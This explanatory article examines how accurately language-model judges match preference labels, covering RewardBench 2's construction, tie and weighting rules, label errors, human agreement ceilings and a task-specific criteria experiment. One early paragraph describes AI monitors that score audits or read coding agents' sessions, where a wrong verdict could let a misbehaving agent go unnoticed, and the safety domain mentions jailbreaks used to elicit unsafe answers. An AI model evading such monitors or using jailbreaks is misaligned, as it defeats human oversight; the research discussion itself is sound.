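# How accurate language models are as judges of preference, and what criteria and ensembling change

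## What is a model-based judge, and how is its accuracy measured?

A model-based judge is a language model instructed to evaluate text. It is given a question and one or more answers, and it replies with a score or its choice of the best answer. The answers usually come from other language models. Developers use these judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many chatbot requests have no answer key that a program could use to check the reply. Examples include requests for a travel article, advice on a letter, or an explanation for a child. The practice is also called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model.

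Model-based judges became popular after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They tested GPT-4 as a judge of chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

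Judges are now used for much more than benchmarks. Developers use them to produce preference data, meaning records of which of two answers is better, to train other models. One such training set, the Tulu preference mix, contains 270,000 verdicts by GPT-4o, according to Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) in *RewardBench 2*. Companies also use judges in the tests that a new version of a product must pass before release, and in live monitoring for policy violations, as Lail and Markham (2026) note in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*.

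Some model-based judges are used for safety work. Anthropic runs an automated audit in which one model probes the model under test in simulated scenarios and a separate judge scores the resulting behaviour. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions per model and roughly 30 scored dimensions. Anthropic included the audit's results in the alignment assessment of its model Mythos 5.1. At OpenAI, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the sessions of internal coding agents after they end and passes suspicious ones to people, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. The consequences of a wrong verdict can range from a reordered leaderboard to a misbehaving agent going unnoticed.

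### Rating and direct comparison

In rating, the judge sees one answer at a time and scores it on a scale, usually 1 to 10. A short rating prompt might read:

> Below are a user's question and one reply. Consider whether the reply is correct, useful and complete. Give your reasons in a sentence or two, then end with a whole number from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent).

In direct comparison, the judge sees two or more answers at once and names the best:

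> Below are a user's question and four replies, marked A to D. Decide which reply serves the user best. Ignore the order and length of the replies. Give your reasons briefly, then end with that reply's letter.

The prompts that researchers use are longer but similar. The official rating prompt of RewardBench 2, a benchmark described below, lists six qualities for the judge to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Zheng and colleagues' prompt for comparing two answers lets the judge declare a tie, whereas the prompt for comparing four answers in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) requires it to pick one.

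When a judge rates answers, the answer with the highest score is taken as its choice. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses a scale of 1 to 5, then checks the inferred winner against a human label. The same test can therefore be used for judges that rate answers and judges that compare them.

Ratings may fail to separate two answers that differ only slightly, and the scale can shift when a developer swaps one judge model for another. Comparing answers in pairs quickly takes more judgments, since ten answers need only ten ratings but make 45 pairs. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their positions, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. They chose that test to be hard (people could not always tell the answers apart either), and GPT-4 is an old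 model now, but any comparison prompt still has to put one answer first, which a rating prompt avoids.

### Judges and reward models

A reward model does a similar job by other means. Developers train it on preference data until it gives any answer a numerical score, and it needs no instructions about what to look for. The data come in pairs: for each prompt, one answer that a person or an automatic process chose and one that lost. The usual training recipe, which Malik and colleagues follow, assumes that when the model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the first is the better one equals

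exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73 that the higher-scored answer is preferred. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)), where r is an answer's score. It is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one. Both the probability and the penalty depend only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 2 has no meaning on its own.

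*JudgeStealer* (2026) explains that a developer can redirect a prompted judge by rewriting its instructions, while the training data fix what a reward model looks for. However, a prompted judge's verdict may also change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers, or the randomness in its text generation. A reward model usually gives no written explanation. On a benchmark, it scores each answer separately, as a rating judge does, and the answer with the higher score is taken as its preference. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set of answer pairs, handles reward models this way.

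A rating judge is also more likely than a reward model to give two answers the same score, which matters for scoring. The judge chooses from ten whole numbers, while a reward has so many decimal places that two answers hardly ever receive exactly the same one.

### Accuracy and the chance level

Researchers test a judge on a preference benchmark, which is a set of prompts with candidate answers. For each prompt, one answer is labeled in advance as the best, and this label is called the reference label. A judge's accuracy is the share of prompts for which its choice matches the reference label.

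An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% with two candidates per item and 25% with four. Suppose a judge recognises the best answer on a share *s* of the items and guesses on the rest. With *n* candidates, its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*. An accuracy of 70% then means that the judge recognises the best answer on 40% of the items if there are two candidates, but on 60% if there are four. Real judges do not divide so neatly into knowing and guessing, but the calculation shows why percentages from two-answer and four-answer benchmarks are not directly comparable.

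More candidates also make the task harder, because the right answer has to beat every wrong one. A judge that prefers the right answer to each of three wrong answers 80% of the time will rank it first between 40% of the time, if its mistakes all fall on different items, and 80% of the time, if they fall on the same items.

### How RewardBench 2 was built

RewardBench 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), with co-authors at the University of Washington and the AI company Cohere. Malik and colleagues designed it for reward models but also tested prompted language models on it, and it has become a common test for judges. It contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones. About 70% of the prompts are questions that people had asked chatbots and that had not appeared in earlier tests. Malik and colleagues used new prompts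 because they wanted to know whether a good score predicts good results elsewhere, and reused test questions would have made that harder to determine.

The domains differ most in how the makers decided which answer was right.

Precise instruction following (160 items) has the most mechanical labels. The makers added a constraint to each prompt, such as a ban on the letter "u", and used small programs to check which answers obeyed it. Each item has one answer that obeys the constraint and three that do not, all from the same language model. If the answers came from different models, a judge might have to compare a clumsy answer that obeys the constraint with an excellent one that breaks it, and it would be unclear which should win. The makers dropped the most extreme constraints for the same reason, because obeying them ruined the text.

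For the 183 mathematics items, several models answered each question five times, and the most common result became the provisional answer key. A small language model then marked each answer against that key. This marking was unreliable because answers differ in units and rounding, so every item was checked by hand.

Language models supplied the labels for Factuality (475 items). GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer from each set of four. Items on which the two models disagreed, around 30% of the total, were discarded. Some of the wrong answers are ordinary mistakes. Others come from models instructed to insert subtle errors, and reward models caught these more easily.

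The safety domain (450 items) pairs one answer that properly declines a request with three that comply. GPT-4o sorted the answers using written rubrics, and the benchmark's creators checked half of the items themselves. Recent models decline most such requests, so the creators had to collect complying answers from weak or deliberately unsafe models, or use simple jailbreaks to get them. They left out several contested categories, including subjective questions. Since the right answer always declines, a judge that always prefers refusals would do well here.

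For focus (495 items), the labels come from how the items were built. A language model rewrote each prompt slightly, and the answers to the rewritten prompts became the wrong answers, which read well but don't answer the original prompt. The makers verified that this method works but did not inspect every item.

The last domain, Ties, has 102 items, written by hand with some help from AI. Its questions have many right answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. A good scorer should rate every right answer above every wrong one and rate the right answers about equally. If "red" gets 9, "green" gets 8 and "beige" gets 3, the gap between right and wrong is five points and the spread among the right answers is only one. The domain's score combines the two requirements, so it rewards this pattern. In the rest of the discussion, a tie instead means an item on which two or more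 answers share the judge's highest score.

How far these labels deserve trust is a separate matter from how the benchmark counts matches with them.

### From ratings to a score

By default, Ai2's code for the benchmark has a prompted judge compare the four answers directly, but it can have the judge rate them instead. The Ties domain always uses ratings because some of its prompts have more than 20 answers. Malik and colleagues tried both formats on each language model and reported the better result, which slightly favours the judges.

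In an invented example, a judge rates four answers to the question of which planet in the solar system has the shortest day. It gives 9 to Jupiter, the correct answer, 7 to Saturn, 4 to Earth and 2 to Mercury. The judge earns one point because the correct answer alone has the highest score.

Now suppose the judge gives scores of 8, 8, 4 and 2, so the right answer ties with a wrong one for the top score. The judge earns 0.5 under the official rule. It would earn 0.33 if the right answer were in a three-way tie for the top score, and 0.25 if all four answers tied. These are the averages it would earn by breaking each tie at random. Lail and Markham apply a stricter rule that counts any tie for the top score as wrong, so the judge earns 0. They argue that a judge should not be rewarded for failing to tell answers apart.

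Both rules are defensible, but they have different chance levels. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would score 25% under the official rule and 0% under the strict one. A judge that drew each rating at random from 1 to 10 would average 25% under the official rule and about 20% under the strict one. On a set of 100 items with 70 clear successes, 20 clear failures and 10 two-way ties that include the right answer, a judge would score 75% under the official rule and 70% under the strict one. A technique that only breaks ties can therefore raise a strict score without making the judge much better.

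Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2*, a database of item-by-item results for 188 models, has fractional credits, which indicate ties, in only about 2% of its rows. But most of the database's rows probably come from reward models, which rarely tie. Malik and colleagues observed that prompted judges tend to give several of the four answers the same rating.

The official RewardBench 2 total is the unweighted mean of six domain scores. Every domain counts equally whatever its size, so one item in precise instruction following moves the total about three times as much as one item in focus. Lail and Markham leave out the Ties domain and pool the remaining items, so that each item counts equally. With a single rating per answer, their GPT-5.4 judge reaches 71.7% over the pooled items, but the same verdicts give a plain mean of 65.8% across the five domains, because the judge is weakest in one of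 the smallest domains. Their RewardBench 2 figures therefore differ from those on the official leaderboard in the tie rule, the domains included and the weighting.

### How much can 160 items tell?

That weak domain is precise instruction following, where Lail and Markham found that the same judge got 54 of 159 items right, or 34.0%. Another 159 prompts of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure, and a 95% confidence interval indicates how much the figure could vary. If researchers drew many such sets of prompts and computed an interval from each in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the judge's true accuracy on prompts of that kind.

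The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* items is *p* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.34 and *n* = 159, the margin is 7.4 percentage points either way. Lail and Markham used a bootstrap instead. They drew items at random from their results, putting each one back before the next draw, and recomputed the accuracy. They repeated this 2,000 times to see how much the accuracy varied, and got a margin of 7.6 points. The judge's true accuracy on such prompts could plausibly be from about 26% to 42%, and the lower end is barely above the 25% expected from picking one of the four answers at random.

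The width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. Over all 1,729 items that the judge scored, the interval is plus or minus 2.1 points.

A seven-point gap between two judges on this domain may not reflect a real difference in accuracy. Their separate confidence intervals are a poor way to check, because both judges answered the same items. A better comparison uses only the items that one judge got right and the other got wrong. Suppose there are 21 such items, and the higher-scoring judge is right on 16 and the other on 5. If the judges were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 3% of the time. If there are instead 69 such items, split 40 to 29, the lead is still 11 items, but chance could easily explain it. Lail and Markham use paired comparisons like this for their main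 results.

All of these intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling the test items. They leave out variation between runs of the judge, which Lail and Markham did not measure because they collected their data only once. They also don't account for errors in the reference labels, and adding more items with the same errors would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

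## How accurate are judges on preference benchmarks, and how far can the labels be trusted?

A model's measured accuracy as a judge can vary widely between benchmarks. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, matches the reference label on 87% of items in RewardBench, 68% in a benchmark of human preferences and 57% in JudgeBench. The benchmarks differ in task difficulty, chance level and scoring rules, and some of their labels are doubtful.

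### Scores on six benchmarks

| Benchmark | Year | The judge's task | Score from guessing | Scores of prompted judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2024 | Pick the better of two answers | 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84.2%, GPT-4o 86.7% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), human preference part | 2024 | Pick the answer that a person preferred, out of two | 50% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.3%, GPT-4o 67.7% |
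| JudgeBench | 2024 | Pick the correct answer out of two, in both orders | 25% | GPT-4o 56.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%, o3-mini 80.9% |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 2025 | Pick the answer that makes better use of a source text, in both orders | 25% | o1 55.3% |
| RewardBench 2 | 2025 | Pick the best of four answers | 25% | GPT-4o 64.9%, Claude Opus 4 76.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 77.2% |
| LongJudgeBench | 2026 | Score, compare or rank long documents | about 50% | GPT-5.2 46%, GLM-5.1 61% |

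The figures for RewardBench and PPE come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which compares judges and reward models on seven benchmarks. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and many of its items are now too easy to separate good judges from mediocre ones. For example, *CARMO* (2024) reports that GPT-4o picks working code over buggy code about 99% of the time in each of six programming languages. The same model scores 60% on the coding pairs in JudgeBench.

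*JudgeBench* makes its pairs harder to judge by using difficult questions with known answers that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the 350 pairs therefore contains a correct answer and an incorrect one by the same model, in much the same style.

*JudgeBench* shows the judge each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. The judge earns the point if it picks the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. A judge that tossed a coin each time would be right both times on only 25% of the pairs, although *JudgeBench* describes random guessing as 50% accurate. A judge that always chose the first answer would score zero. This explains how PandaLM, an early model trained specifically for judging, could score 13%. GPT-4o's 57% is a weak result, but it is 32 points above the coin-tossing score.

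ContextualJudgeBench also requires a judge to pick the better answer in both orders. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) built its 2,000 pairs from tasks such as summarising a document or answering a question from search results. The judge has to read the source text to tell whether an answer is faithful to it. OpenAI's o1 scored highest of the 20 models tested, at 55.3%. The best model trained specifically for judging reached 51.4%.

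Most of these scores are out of date, since the models are from 2024 and 2025. In Lail and Markham's RewardBench 2 results from early 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 71.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.3%, with one rating per answer and reasoning switched off. Stronger models have come out since. But a newer or larger model is not always a better judge. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.7%, almost ten points below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

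LongJudgeBench is the only one of these benchmarks with long answers. Answers in RewardBench 2 average 312 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For LongJudgeBench, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, collected research reports, scientific surveys, stories and medical reviews that average more than 9,000 tokens. They tested eight judges, counting one model with and without reasoning as two. With a plain prompt, the judges averaged 53%, and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 61%. The highest score in any setup was 67%, from Qwen3-Max with reference material to check against, but that average excludes creative writing, which has no suitable references.

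Guessing would score roughly 50% on LongJudgeBench, so some of these judges did no better than chance. This is partly because of the scoring rules. A judge must rate two documents equally if the experts did, and an item counts as an error if a document is too long for the judge to read or the judge refuses to score it. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the two medical reviews in a pair, GPT-5.2 chose the same position, and therefore the other review, 56% of the time.

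### Which tasks are hard?

RewardBench 2 reports a separate score for each kind of task. The first two columns below come from Malik and colleagues. The last two come from Lail and Markham, who count all ties as errors, so scores are best compared within a column rather than across columns.

| Domain | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instruction following | 55.3% | 41.9% | 34.0% | 38.1% |
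| Mathematics | 81.1% | 74.9% | 61.2% | 75.3% |
| Factuality | 65.7% | 82.7% | 76.4% | 71.6% |
| Focus | 86.7% | 86.2% | 70.1% | 72.1% |
| Safety | 90.9% | 89.5% | 87.3% | 84.2% |

Precise instruction following is the hardest domain for all four judges. The four answers are similar in quality and differ mainly in whether they obey the constraint, so a judge may have to notice a single stray letter in an otherwise fine paragraph. The standard rating prompt also doesn't mention obeying instructions. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model that Lail and Markham tested, scored 26% here with a single rating, about the same as picking at random.

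Safety is the easiest domain, partly because the right answer is always a refusal. In the focus domain, the wrong answers address a slightly different question, and a careful reader can usually spot the mismatch.

Mathematics is harder because the judge may have to work out the solution itself. *JudgeBench* tested this by asking four models to solve the problems as well as judge the answers. Overall, a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy as a solver. GPT-4o, for example, solved 55% of the problems and judged 57% of the pairs correctly. The two accuracies differed much more within subjects. In mathematics, GPT-4o solved 59% of the problems but judged 75% of the pairs correctly, while in coding it solved 74% and judged only 60% correctly. The size of each gap is uncertain because there were only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, but the other three models were also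 better at judging than solving in mathematics and worse in coding. It seems to be easier to find a flaw in a proof than a bug in a plausible program.

The difficulty also depends on which model wrote the answers, and a benchmark is unusually hard for the model whose answers it uses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on the JudgeBench pairs, which GPT-4o wrote, but only 45% on a second set that the researchers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's own answers. A model that cannot reliably solve a problem is also likely to have trouble telling its good attempts from its bad ones.

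Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell as documents grew longer in only three of their six datasets, so length alone doesn't explain judges' low accuracy on long documents. Judges did worst where quality was hard to define or took expertise to assess, as in the medical reviews. They could also overrate an answer for its broad coverage. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The report written in response ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered the software at length, but had only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

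### Why two RewardBench 2 scores may not be comparable

In Lail and Markham's results, GPT-5.4 scores 71.7% when every item counts equally but 65.8% when each of the five domains does. Most of the difference comes from precise instruction following, which has only 9% of the items but a fifth of the weight in the domain average.

The choice of method can even change which judge comes first:

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
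|---|---|---|
| Official total: mean of six domains | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Mean of five domains, without Ties | 75.9% | 75.0% |
| Five domains weighted by number of items | 78.7% | 80.9% |

Gemini does better on precise instruction following (160 items), and Claude does better on factuality (475 items). Both judges' verdicts are the same in the first row and the last.

GPT-5.4's score of 71.7%, against 76.5% for the older Claude Opus 4, therefore doesn't show that judges have got worse. Weighting both scores by items widens the gap to nine points, but the scoring rules still differ. Malik and colleagues reported the better of two prompt formats and gave partial credit for ties, whereas GPT-5.4 got no credit for the 20% of items on which it tied. Half credit for those items would add about ten points at most, enough to close the gap.

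JudgeBench scores also depend on how the results are averaged. *JudgeBench* reports 80.9% for o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, over all 350 pairs. Liu and colleagues list the same result as 86.2% because they weight the four subjects equally. The 42 coding pairs, all of which o3-mini judged correctly, then count as much as the 154 knowledge pairs.

### How do prompted judges compare with trained reward models?

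Liu and colleagues tested prompted judges and reward models on the same benchmarks. The table shows two of each. The reward models are INF-ORM, from 2024, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Skywork-Reward-V2, from 2025, with 8 billion.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (judge) | 86.7% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 67.1% | 59.8% |
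| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 84.2% | 64.7% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 64.8% |
| INF-ORM (reward model) | 95.1% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 64.4% | 70.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (reward model) | 96.4% | 84.1% | 77.3% | 83.4% | 80.0% |

INF-ORM beats GPT-4o by more than eight points on RewardBench but trails it by more than three points at predicting which answer people prefer. Its high RewardBench score seems to come partly from skills specific to that benchmark. Liu and colleagues also compared 31 leading reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently improve results on newer benchmarks. Of the 20 reward models with the highest RewardBench scores, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

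Style also strongly affects INF-ORM's judgements. On another benchmark, RM-Bench, the model picked the correct answer 92% of the time when style favoured that answer, and 54% of the time when style favoured the wrong one.

Skywork-Reward-V2 is small but does better than both judges on all five measures, most likely because of its training data. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public collections, and kept 26 million. Human annotators carefully checked a small part of the data, and language models then labelled more, using those examples as a guide.

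The lead over newer judges is harder to measure, because the judges in this comparison date from 2024. RewardBench 2 allows a rough check. Weighting Skywork-Reward-V2's five domain scores by number of items, as Lail and Markham do, gives an accuracy of about 89%, against 71.7% for GPT-5.4 with a single rating. The strict rule on ties barely lowers a reward model's score, so some of the difference comes from the scoring, but ties alone can't explain a gap of 17 points.

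Reward models and prompted judges are more evenly matched on JudgeBench. *JudgeBench* reports that a Skywork reward model from 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 64.3%, but Claude had the harder test because a prompted judge has to be right with the answers in both orders. A reward model scores each answer separately, so order cannot affect it, and guessing would earn it 50%. Skywork-Reward-V2 beats o3-mini on knowledge questions (77% to 68%), but o3-mini leads on reasoning (90% to 76%) and coding (100% to 79%).

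Some developers combine the two approaches by training a language model to write out its evaluations. These models can also score higher on RewardBench than on other benchmarks. EvalPlanner, for example, scored 93.9% on RewardBench but 50.9% on JudgeBench.

### How much of the error lies in the labels?

When a judge disagrees with a reference label, either could be wrong. In RewardBench 2, the labels are most reliable in the two domains where judges most obviously struggle. Programs determined the labels for precise instruction following, and people checked every item in mathematics. Almost all of the disagreements in these domains must therefore be the judges' errors.

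The factuality labels are more doubtful because they rest on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Discarding the items on which the two models disagreed removed many mistakes, but not the ones that both models make. It also removed questions that confused only one model, so the remaining items may be easier than typical factual questions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o labelled the items in the factuality domain, but as judges of those same items they score only 73% and 57%, according to Malik and colleagues. Yet Claude had picked the labelled answer on every item when asked only which answer was most accurate. The benchmark's prompts instead ask about overall quality, and a more detailed answer may win on quality despite a factual error, so much of the measured error depends on the question the judge is asked. Randomness in the model's replies probably explains some of the difference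 too.

There are some signs that judges score higher when the test labels come from a model they resemble. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two sets of preference data: the Tulu mix, in which GPT-4o had chosen the winners, and a Skywork set drawn from several existing datasets. On factuality, where GPT-4o also helped to make the test labels, the models trained on the Tulu mix scored 8 to 13 points higher across all five base models. On focus, where the labels do not depend on GPT-4o's judgments, the models trained on the Skywork data scored higher in every case. This pattern would be expected if the reward models had learned GPT-4o's idea of accuracy, including its mistakes, but it does not prove bias, because the Tulu mix may simply teach more about factual accuracy.

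Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it may seem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, so the majority view was unusually well established. The models disagreed with that view on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, but the human majority had chosen a different one on 29 of these.

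All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, though not always in the same way. In about half of their wrong verdicts on these pairs, they mistakenly reported a contradiction, which suggests a shared tendency rather than careless human labelling. A researcher with labels from only one or two people might well have concluded that the label was wrong instead. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so these error rates would not apply to simple factual questions. But if nine models can agree on a wrong verdict, so can the two models that labelled the factuality items.

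A small share of wrong labels would not explain the scores of current judges. Suppose that a share *e* of the labels is wrong, that these errors are random, and that a judge truly finds the best of four answers on a share *t* of the items. Its measured accuracy would then be about

*t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e*/3.

A judge's measured accuracy includes the items on which the judge and the label are both right, and those on which both are wrong and happen to choose the same answer. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a judge whose true accuracy is 70% will score 67%, and a perfect judge will score 95%. For a perfect judge to score only 76% on factuality, as GPT-5.4 did, almost a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong.

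Random label errors also shrink the measured differences between judges, though only slightly. With 5% of labels wrong, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 9.3. Errors that a judge shares with the labels are more serious, because they can reverse a ranking. If one judge repeats all the labelling model's mistakes and another avoids them all, the first judge's wrong answers raise its score by five points relative to the second's.

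When a model matches nearly all of a benchmark's labels, few of them can be wrong unless the model has learned the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues report that an experimental version of Skywork-Reward-V2 matched 99% of the focus labels and 97% of the safety labels. It matched 88% of the factuality labels, so more of those could be wrong. It matched only 68% in precise instruction following, but programs generate those labels, so judges and reward models can still improve a lot there.

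Labelling errors are a larger problem in the data that developers use to train reward models. Liu and colleagues discarded 14 million of their 40 million pairs, then swapped the winner and the loser in some of the discarded pairs and added those to the training data. The average score of their 8-billion-parameter model over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8% to 88.6%. If most of the original labels on those pairs had been right, reversing them should have made the model worse.

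### How often do people agree with each other?

Many requests have no single right answer, and their labels record what people preferred. A judge cannot match such labels perfectly when people disagree. In Zheng and colleagues' study, for example, the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time.

The highest possible score depends on how the disagreement is spread. Suppose each label is one person's choice.

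- If 89% of people prefer the same answer on every item, two people chosen at random will agree about 81% of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's answer will match 89% of the labels.
- If everyone agrees on 62% of the items and people split evenly on the rest, two people will again agree 81% of the time. But now no judge can be expected to match more than 81% of the labels.

In general, if two people agree on a share *a* of the items, the ceiling lies between *a* and (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2. GPT-4's 85% agreement with the experts in that study falls inside this range. It is higher than the experts' agreement with each other, but this does not show that GPT-4 had better judgment, because a judge that follows the majority will match a randomly chosen expert more often than another expert would.

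Scores on the human preference part of PPE may be close to such a ceiling. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores 77% on it, and its experimental version scores 80%. If PPE's annotators agree with each other about as often as Zheng and colleagues' experts did, scores in the high 80s may be the best any judge can get. JudgeBench's two-answer items have objective labels, so a perfect judge should score close to 100% on them.

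Benchmark makers can raise the maximum accuracy a judge can reach by keeping only clear cases. LongJudgeBench, for example, keeps only creative writing pairs on which at least two of three annotators agreed and the scores differed by at least one point on a scale of 0 to 3. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it leaves out the close calls that a judge will meet in practice.

People agree less about long documents. Chen and colleagues note that experts agreed with each other 68% of the time on one set of research reports in LongJudgeBench. If each label came from one expert, the ceiling on a judge's accuracy would lie between 68% and 80%. The benchmark uses the average score of three experts, which is steadier, so the real ceiling is probably higher. With a plain prompt, the judges scored between 38% and 64% on these reports, so the best judge was already close to the experts' own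 rate of agreement.

On the reports that Chen and colleagues collected themselves, the judges fell much further short. The averaged human scores had a reliability of 0.76, where 1 means that annotators' disagreements have no effect. A perfect judge's scores could therefore correlate with the human scores at about 0.87 (the square root of 0.76), but the highest correlation for any judge was 0.38. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the judges' correlations were calculated separately for each research task, but human disagreement could hardly explain so large a gap.

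Human agreement can also be very high when the answers differ plainly in quality. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored answers from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards. The average correlation between two people's scores was 0.97. Scores from two small judge models correlated with the human average at only 0.28 and 0.34, so unreliable labels do not explain the judges' poor results.

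The quality of preference labels also depends on how annotators work. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of having people check preference data by training a reward model on the results of each. The reward model's average score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and by 3.2 points when they could also consult detailed instructions, search engines and other AI models. A quick human opinion is not necessarily a good standard for judging a model, especially on factual questions or code.

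Even careful annotators need a rule for weighing one quality against another. For ContextualJudgeBench, Xu and colleagues put faithfulness to the source first, then completeness, then brevity. Between two faithful answers, a complete one therefore beats a shorter one that leaves out something essential. This order suits many uses, but a company that wants one-sentence replies might prefer the shorter answer in some pairs, and a judge that followed the company's preference would lose points on the benchmark.

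## What does one sentence of task-specific criteria change?

The standard rating prompt for RewardBench 2 lists the same six qualities whether the answer is a proof or a travel article. A simple way to improve a judge might be to add a sentence about what matters in the task. Lail (2026) tried this with GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, and Lail and Markham extended the experiment to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The extra sentence raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.0 percentage points when the model rated each answer once. The Claude models gained less, and Sonnet became worse at judging mathematics.

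### How the experiment worked

Lail and Markham had the judges rate the answers to 1,753 RewardBench 2 items, leaving out the Ties domain and switching reasoning off. They used a temperature of 1.0, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At that temperature, a judge can give the same answer a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next.

Each domain had its own criterion, which went at the end of the first of the prompt's three notes. For mathematics, the notes then looked roughly like this, with the original wording paraphrased and the start of the new sentence in bold:

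> 1. Consider qualities such as how helpful, accurate and detailed the answer is. **Focus on whether the mathematical reasoning is logically valid** ...
> 2. Start with a brief explanation.
> 3. Finish with a whole number from 1 to 10.

The rest of the sentence mentions the steps and the final answer. The factuality criterion covers false or unsupported claims, the focus criterion covers staying on topic, the precise instruction following criterion covers meeting every explicit constraint, and the safety criterion covers refusing harmful requests. Nothing else in the prompt changed, so a judge marking a proof was still instructed to consider creativity.

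Lail fixed the criteria before collecting any data, which rules out trying several wordings and reporting the best. But the criteria closely follow the descriptions Malik and colleagues had already published of how they built each domain of the benchmark. The criterion for precise instruction following, for example, describes exactly the property that separates the right answer from the wrong ones.

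Adding the sentence of criteria raised the cost of judging an item with GPT-5.4 only slightly, from 1.33 to 1.40 US cents. It also changed which items the service's content filter blocked, so GPT-5.4 scored 1,729 items without the criteria and 1,738 with them. Lail recalculated the main GPT results on about 1,710 items that the filter allowed under every main version of the prompt, and no figure moved by more than 0.2 points.

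### GPT-5.4 improves, mainly in mathematics

The table shows GPT-5.4's accuracy with a single rating per answer and with the mean of eight ratings.

| Domain | One rating, standard prompt | One rating, with criterion | Eight ratings, standard prompt | Eight ratings, with criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.2% | 73.2% | 74.9% | 79.2% |
| Factuality | 76.4% | 77.9% | 86.7% | 89.1% |
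| Focus | 70.1% | 72.3% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| Precise instruction following | 34.0% | 32.1% | 44.7% | 48.8% |
| All five domains, including safety | 71.7% | 74.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% |

With one rating, adding the criteria raised the number of mathematics items the judge got right from 112 to 134 out of 183. Mathematics makes up a tenth of the items but accounts for about 1.3 points of the 3-point overall gain. Most of the rest comes from safety and focus.

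The mathematics gain is 12.0 points, plus or minus 9.5 if the two prompts' results are treated as unrelated samples. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because both prompts were tested on the same items. Lail called the gain "directional rather than strictly significant" because the prompts' confidence intervals overlap slightly. That is too cautious, since overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference. But this gain is the largest of five changes, and the largest of several noisy changes tends to be an overestimate. With eight ratings, the gain is 4.3 points, well within the margin of error.

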